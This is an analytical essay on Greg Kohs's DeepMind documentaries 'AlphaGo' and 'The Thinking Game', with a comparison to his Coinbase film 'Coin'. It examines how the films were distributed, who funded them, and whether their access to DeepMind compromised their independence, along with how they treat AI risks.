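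The film opened in New York on 29 September 2017 and in Los Angeles the next month, and Netflix distributed it. It had become free on YouTube by 24 March 2020, when The Loop shared the complete film in *AlphaGo full documentary movie* (2020).

"The Thinking Game" took longer to reach a large audience. The 83-minute film had its world premiere at the festival on 7 June 2024 and screened twice more over the following week, according to Tribeca's *The Thinking Game*. Krieg again produced, and Kohs directed, shot and co-produced the film. Dore and Jonathan Fildes were executive producers, and Dan Deacon wrote the music. The festival also showed the earlier film again that year as a retrospective, according to Tribeca's *AlphaGo* (2024). The Nobel Prize that the filmmakers had hoped for was announced four months after the premiere. Eight days after the announcement, on 17 October 2024, Elon University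 in North Carolina held one of the first American campus screenings.

Viewers could pay to watch the film at home from 7 February 2025 through Amazon, iTunes and Google. It opened in British cinemas on 21 March through Dartmouth Films, according to Tayor in *The Thinking Game (2024)*. Elkon reported in *THE THINKING GAME* that American cinemas showed it through the In Real Life Movie Club. Google DeepMind released it free on its YouTube channel on 25 November 2025 to celebrate AlphaFold's fifth anniversary.

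By late December, Hassabis was celebrating 200 million views there in four weeks, in a post quoted in Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025). The most recent dated count is 301,913,693 views on 17 February 2026, from *The Thinking Game*, an essay by Chen (2026), an executive at the company FindTube.ai. The Express Tribune had put the figure near 300 million on 19 January, so growth had slowed sharply by mid-February.

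These view counts do not show how many people watched to the end. Chen also recorded 189,405 likes, or about one for every 1,600 views, which is very low for a popular YouTube video. YouTube's public count can include plays of a video as an advertisement, so paid promotion might explain both the low rate of likes and the sudden slowdown. That is only a guess, and interest in a holiday hit can also fade quickly without advertising.

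## Whether the DeepMind films are independent documentaries or company publicity

Admirers of the films point to moments that Kohs, an outsider, filmed while the research could still have failed. In "AlphaGo", shortly before the match in Seoul, a team member tells colleagues that they have just lost a test game in a way that "would have made us look extremely foolish" in public, according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript of the film. In "The Thinking Game", the AlphaFold team wins an international contest in predicting protein shapes, nearly 50 per cent ahead of the runner-up, but admits that its predictions are still too poor for biologists to use. "We knew we sucked," a researcher says in Deciphr AI's notes on the film. Kohs filmed the scientists while the result still felt like a failure, which outsiders would probably never have seen without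 him. Looking back after a Nobel Prize, the scientists would probably describe the same result as a step on the way.

Sceptics care more about the terms of Kohs's access. DeepMind let him in, its parent company paid for at least the second film, and both companies stood to gain. They may never need to ask him to remove anything, because a director who wants to come back next month has a reason not to pursue a staff complaint or a quarrel with Google, and employees filmed at work have a reason not to bring one up. On this view, the setbacks in the films are weak evidence of independence, because the team overcomes nearly all of them, and a bad result on the way to a Nobel Prize makes the winners look better. Stronger evidence would be a failure that DeepMind never fixed, or one that reflected badly on its managers as well as its software.

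### Who paid and who decided

Google funded "The Thinking Game" and kept the copyright, according to The Express Tribune's retelling of the Wall Street Journal article. The newspaper concedes that the film is "undeniably flattering" but argues that critics who call it advertising "miss the point", since it shows people and processes that the public rarely sees. This argument doesn't address the complaint about what the film leaves out.

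A copyright owner can normally decide where a film appears and on what terms. Google used that power to release "The Thinking Game" free on DeepMind's YouTube channel, with an announcement inviting viewers into "the heart of our AI lab". Three months earlier, DeepMind's head of communications, Amanda Carl Pratt, had described her priorities to Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). She said people associated DeepMind with AlphaFold, Hassabis and his Nobel Prize, and added, "We're really focused on maintaining a lead there." She also wanted to help people understand AGI, including "why we're doing it". A free film about Hassabis, AlphaFold and AGI fit these priorities well. But Kohs had finished it more than a year before she spoke, so her remarks are better evidence of why the company released it free than of why he made it as he did.

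The finances of "AlphaGo" are less clear. It began as a job for Google's in-house studio, but Google's share of the finished feature's funding does not seem to be public.

Neither Kohs nor Google appears to have said who had final cut, the right to decide what the finished film contains, on either film. The executive producers of "The Thinking Game", Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes, are a partial clue. The Film Collaborative's credits list them without employers, but Dore came from Across the Pond, the agency behind the AlphaZero short. *Bold moves*, a designer's portfolio page, credits him and Tara Struthers under the agency's name on another DeepMind film, about the game-playing program MuZero. Struthers was also a producer of "The Thinking Game", according to the credits in Mansel Stimpson's review for Film Review Daily. So at least two of the feature's producers had made promotional films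 for DeepMind at an outside agency. The published credits don't make clear whether Fildes worked for DeepMind. If he did, the company had one of its own people among the producers, but that wouldn't show whether he could overrule Kohs.

### "Coin"

Another of Kohs's films suggests that final cut may matter less than one would expect. While filming at DeepMind, Kohs was also making "Coin: A Founder's Story" (2022), about Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Coinbase commissioned the film, which cost $2 million. Kohs had full creative control and Armstrong "didn't have the ability to change anything", according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong reflects on Coinbase's origin story*, which accompanied a podcast interview with Armstrong. Armstrong, whose company paid for the film, had an obvious interest in giving that account. He also said he was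 happy with the result.

Coinbase still influenced what material Kohs had to work with. According to Boardroom's *COIN*, Armstrong said that the company's team recorded every important meeting and conversation, "good and bad", and sent Kohs the recordings. Kohs may have been free to use any of them, but someone at Coinbase had first decided which meetings were important.

The finished film includes some episodes that are awkward for Coinbase. After the company bought Neutrino, a firm with members linked to spyware sales to Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Venezuela, users started a campaign to delete their accounts. In 2020 Armstrong refused to take a company position on the Black Lives Matter protests, and staff rebelled. He says in the film he would do the same again, only sooner and more clearly. Axios' *A new doc about the first crypto company to IPO* (2022) credited Kohs with covering several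 of these controversies but concluded that the film's "true agenda" was to warm viewers to Armstrong.

Other critics were harsher. The cryptocurrency news site Protos, in its review *Coinbase*, called the film boring "propaganda" and complained that the two founders never argue on screen. MacColl (2022), in *The Coinbase Story Is Worthy of Cinema*, noted that it included no disgruntled or laid-off employees and didn't mention the rival exchange FTX, which was then taking Coinbase's customers. She blamed much of this on timing, because filming ended soon after Coinbase went public in 2021, before the crypto downturn. Roberts (2022), in *The Coinbase film*, questioned whether a film commissioned by its subject was a documentary. A person close to Armstrong told him that one motive for the film was to avoid the fate of Mark Zuckerberg, whose public image was strongly shaped by the hostile drama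 "The Social Network". Armstrong also stated a wider purpose on Coinbase's page for the film, where he hopes that it "advances the cause of cryptocurrency".

If Armstrong's account is right, Kohs could have made a harsher film and chose not to. A client with no control over the edit can still get a sympathetic portrait by hiring a director who tends to like the people he films. Kohs had been just as warm towards the Sardinas in a film he paid for himself. So even if he had final cut at DeepMind, that would not fully settle whether the films are independent documentaries or company publicity.

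"Coin" also had a worse reception than "The Thinking Game", although both were company-funded. Part of the reason may be what the companies had achieved. Coinbase's shares had lost more than 80 per cent of their value by the time "Coin" came out, according to Protos. AlphaFold had beaten its rivals in a contest where outside organisers compared predictions with laboratory results that the entrants had not seen. Viewers of "The Thinking Game" don't have to take Google's word that AlphaFold worked, which makes the film's admiration easier to accept.

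### Lee Sedol's defeat

The third game in Seoul best supports the argument that "AlphaGo" is more than an advertisement. Lee resigns, and DeepMind has won the match, but one of its team says "I couldn't celebrate" after watching Lee try so hard and be so disappointed. Fan Hui is hurt because Lee abandoned his own style of play. Lee then faces the press and apologises to everyone who had hoped he would win. A viewer quoting the English subtitles on the film's YouTube page gives his words as "I want to apologize for being so powerless."

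At the moment of victory, Kohs focuses on the loser, as a camera operator at NFL Films might follow a beaten defender back to his bench, and he shows DeepMind's staff looking uneasy about what they have done. Companies seldom present a victory this way, and a marketing department would probably not ask for it, even if the humility does the winners no harm.

Kohs is less curious about the terms of the contest. On a call before the match, Lee says he has seen AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and asks how much stronger it has become. Hassabis replies, "I can't say too much, of course," and adds only that it is significantly stronger. Meanwhile, Fan Hui was playing the program morning and afternoon to find its weaknesses for DeepMind, and had found a big one. Lee had to find it himself, in public, after losing three times. Kohs deserves credit for including the call, but nobody in Coconote's transcript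 discusses whether Lee knew what he was agreeing to. Nobody discusses what the match was worth to Google either, although a commentator estimates that up to 80 million people watched the first game.

*How will we face being defeated by machines?* (2017), a review from The Verge, gives the film's central question as "What can we learn from losing?" The closing scenes offer a hopeful answer. One interviewee says that Lee "improved through this machine" and that his humanness "was expanded" by it. Lee seems to say, in a garbled translation from Korean, that the match reminded him why he plays. Both statements may have been sincere. But Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019 and, as another viewer quotes him, called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". Kohs couldn't have known this in 2017, but it makes the ending harder to believe for people who have found the film free on YouTube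 since 2020.

### Every known protein

Viewers of "The Thinking Game" most often replay the meeting in which Hassabis suggests running AlphaFold on every known protein. A colleague has told him that the program could process all one to two billion sequences in about a month.

Working out a single protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and biologists had determined only about 150,000 before AlphaFold, according to Wordspike's notes on the film. The free release therefore changed what an ordinary biologist could look up. The meeting shows how informally the company made such a large decision. DeepMind's head heard a number, saw what it made possible and agreed, whereas a press release would have presented the decision as a strategy.

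Other questions don't seem to come up, such as who outside DeepMind should have a say and whether some of the predictions could help someone do harm. Neither question appears in Wordspike's or Deciphr AI's notes, though both sets are machine-made and could miss a passing line. Some viewers raised the second question after watching. Hassabis discussed AlphaFold and the ethics of highly sophisticated AI in an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, so a documentary maker with years of access could have asked him about such subjects too.

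Somebody in the film calls the structures "gifts to humanity". The phrase is fair, because DeepMind could have kept them or charged for them. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that other scientists had spent decades working out, so the gift was partly theirs. Earlier in the film, Kohs acknowledges this slow laboratory work. He pays less attention to what DeepMind got in return, including a great deal of goodwill towards Google.

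### What the reviewers missed, and what they didn't

In a March 2025 review for the Guardian, Leslie Felperin called "The Thinking Game" a "competent, fluent documentary" and an approachable introduction to AGI, but said it sometimes had the flavour of a "corporate video". Stimpson largely disagreed that month. He thought the film "an honest account that never descends to being propagandist", and Hassabis a fine advocate for his own beliefs.

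Stimpson and Felperin disagree less than those phrases suggest, because a viewer can accept Stimpson's word "honest" and still agree with Felperin about the tone. Stimpson says the film raises the alarming possibility of abuse without debating it, but he doesn't hold this against Kohs, who in his view set out to look back on a decade of research. The Reviews Hub was also favourable, but called the film a "self-propelled documentary" about its subjects and "ultimately a celebratory film". None of the three reviewers accuses Kohs of falsifying anything.

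An honest account of the research still leaves out much of what happened at DeepMind during the years of filming. In March 2022 former employees said that the company had mishandled serious sexual assault complaints, as Kahn reported in Fortune. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, as summarised in The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model. Neither episode comes up in the detailed notes on the film. Stimpson's list of the people featured includes Hassabis's parents but not Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder.

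The "code red" is the hardest of these omissions to excuse. According to Videohighlight's summary, people early in the film worry that a commercial owner might not give research the time it needs, and the answer is that DeepMind kept its independence after Google bought it. By the premiere in 2024, Google had redirected much of the laboratory towards a product. An update would have told viewers how that worry turned out, though it might have spoiled a story that ends with AlphaFold.

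Mallaby also shows that a writer can be close to Hassabis and still ask awkward questions. The Spectator credits Mallaby with an "unrivalled insight" into Hassabis's thinking, and The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* praises him for returning repeatedly to safety. He follows a series of failed attempts to put AI under outside supervision, including an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work. The comparison is a little unfair to Kohs, because a book has far more room than an 83-minute film and Mallaby could include later events. But Mallaby didn't depend on Google to pay for the book or on DeepMind to supply every scene.

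Together, Kohs's two films closely follow the company's own version of its history. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) says the victory in Seoul showed that AI was ready for real scientific problems, and that solving those leads on towards AGI. Mallaby provides independent support for the first step, as he also describes Hassabis declaring on a Seoul street at midnight that protein folding was within reach. The resemblance doesn't make the films false, but someone who watches both will come to see DeepMind much as Hassabis does.

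### The risks of AI

"AlphaGo" has one short passage on the dangers of AI, after the second game and shortly before the third. One speaker senses something "frightening to people about a machine that learns on its own". Another complains that journalists always illustrate the subject with the red-eyed robot from "The Terminator", when existing AI is "closer to a smart washing machine". The film then includes a more serious warning that researchers might keep improving these systems and fail to notice when they become dangerous. Someone who evidently speaks for DeepMind then says that "we're leading the discussion on this" and proposes that the big companies form a working group on ethical use.

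*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a review on the Sloan Foundation's website Science & Film, calls the film's treatment of AI's possible dangers a "passing mention" and says that Kohs makes little effort to get beyond the "confines of conference rooms". The reviewer is right about the dangers. The film moves quickly from a possible danger to an assurance that the people building AI are already thinking about it, and nobody challenges the assurance. The criticism about conference rooms is too harsh, since Kohs also visits the school in Korea where Lee trained as a child, from nine in the morning until nine at night. The reviewer ends by conceding that it is "amazing that he is there".

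The second film spends much more time on the dangers of AI. A match of the war game "StarCraft" played by DeepMind's program AlphaStar leads into a discussion of military AI, and one speaker is "very worried" about some of its uses. Others bring up surveillance, disinformation, possible job losses, and chatbots designed to seem human. The film includes a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists got so caught up in the work that they thought about its morality too late. Another speaker calls the technology industry's motto "move fast and break things" "exactly what we should not be doing".

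These are real warnings, and a film made purely to reassure people would not need them. The Reviews Hub found them "muted", perhaps because they seldom turn into questions about DeepMind's own conduct. The notes on the film give three examples:

- An interviewee calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China that "launched an AI space race". Later somebody worries that "we're in a race to AGI". If AlphaGo helped to start the race, an obvious question is whether DeepMind regrets staging its matches so publicly.
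- Google promised when it bought DeepMind that the technology would not go into military surveillance. Viewers don't learn who could enforce the promise. The question became more pressing in 2026, when DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise amid a deal with the US military.
- A speaker says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at Deep Mind or not", and that the world had better create institutions to protect itself. This may be true, but it is also the usual reason that AI companies give for carrying on, and nobody in the notes argues for slowing down.

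Kohs does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI. When he talks about the DeepMind films, he mostly discusses curiosity, access and the emotions on people's faces. Science & Film wrote that he "seems to buy into the idea that machines will help humans be better humans", but the basis for this is a remark by an interviewee in "AlphaGo". A director can include a hopeful remark without sharing the hope, or a warning about military AI without having decided what anyone should do about it.
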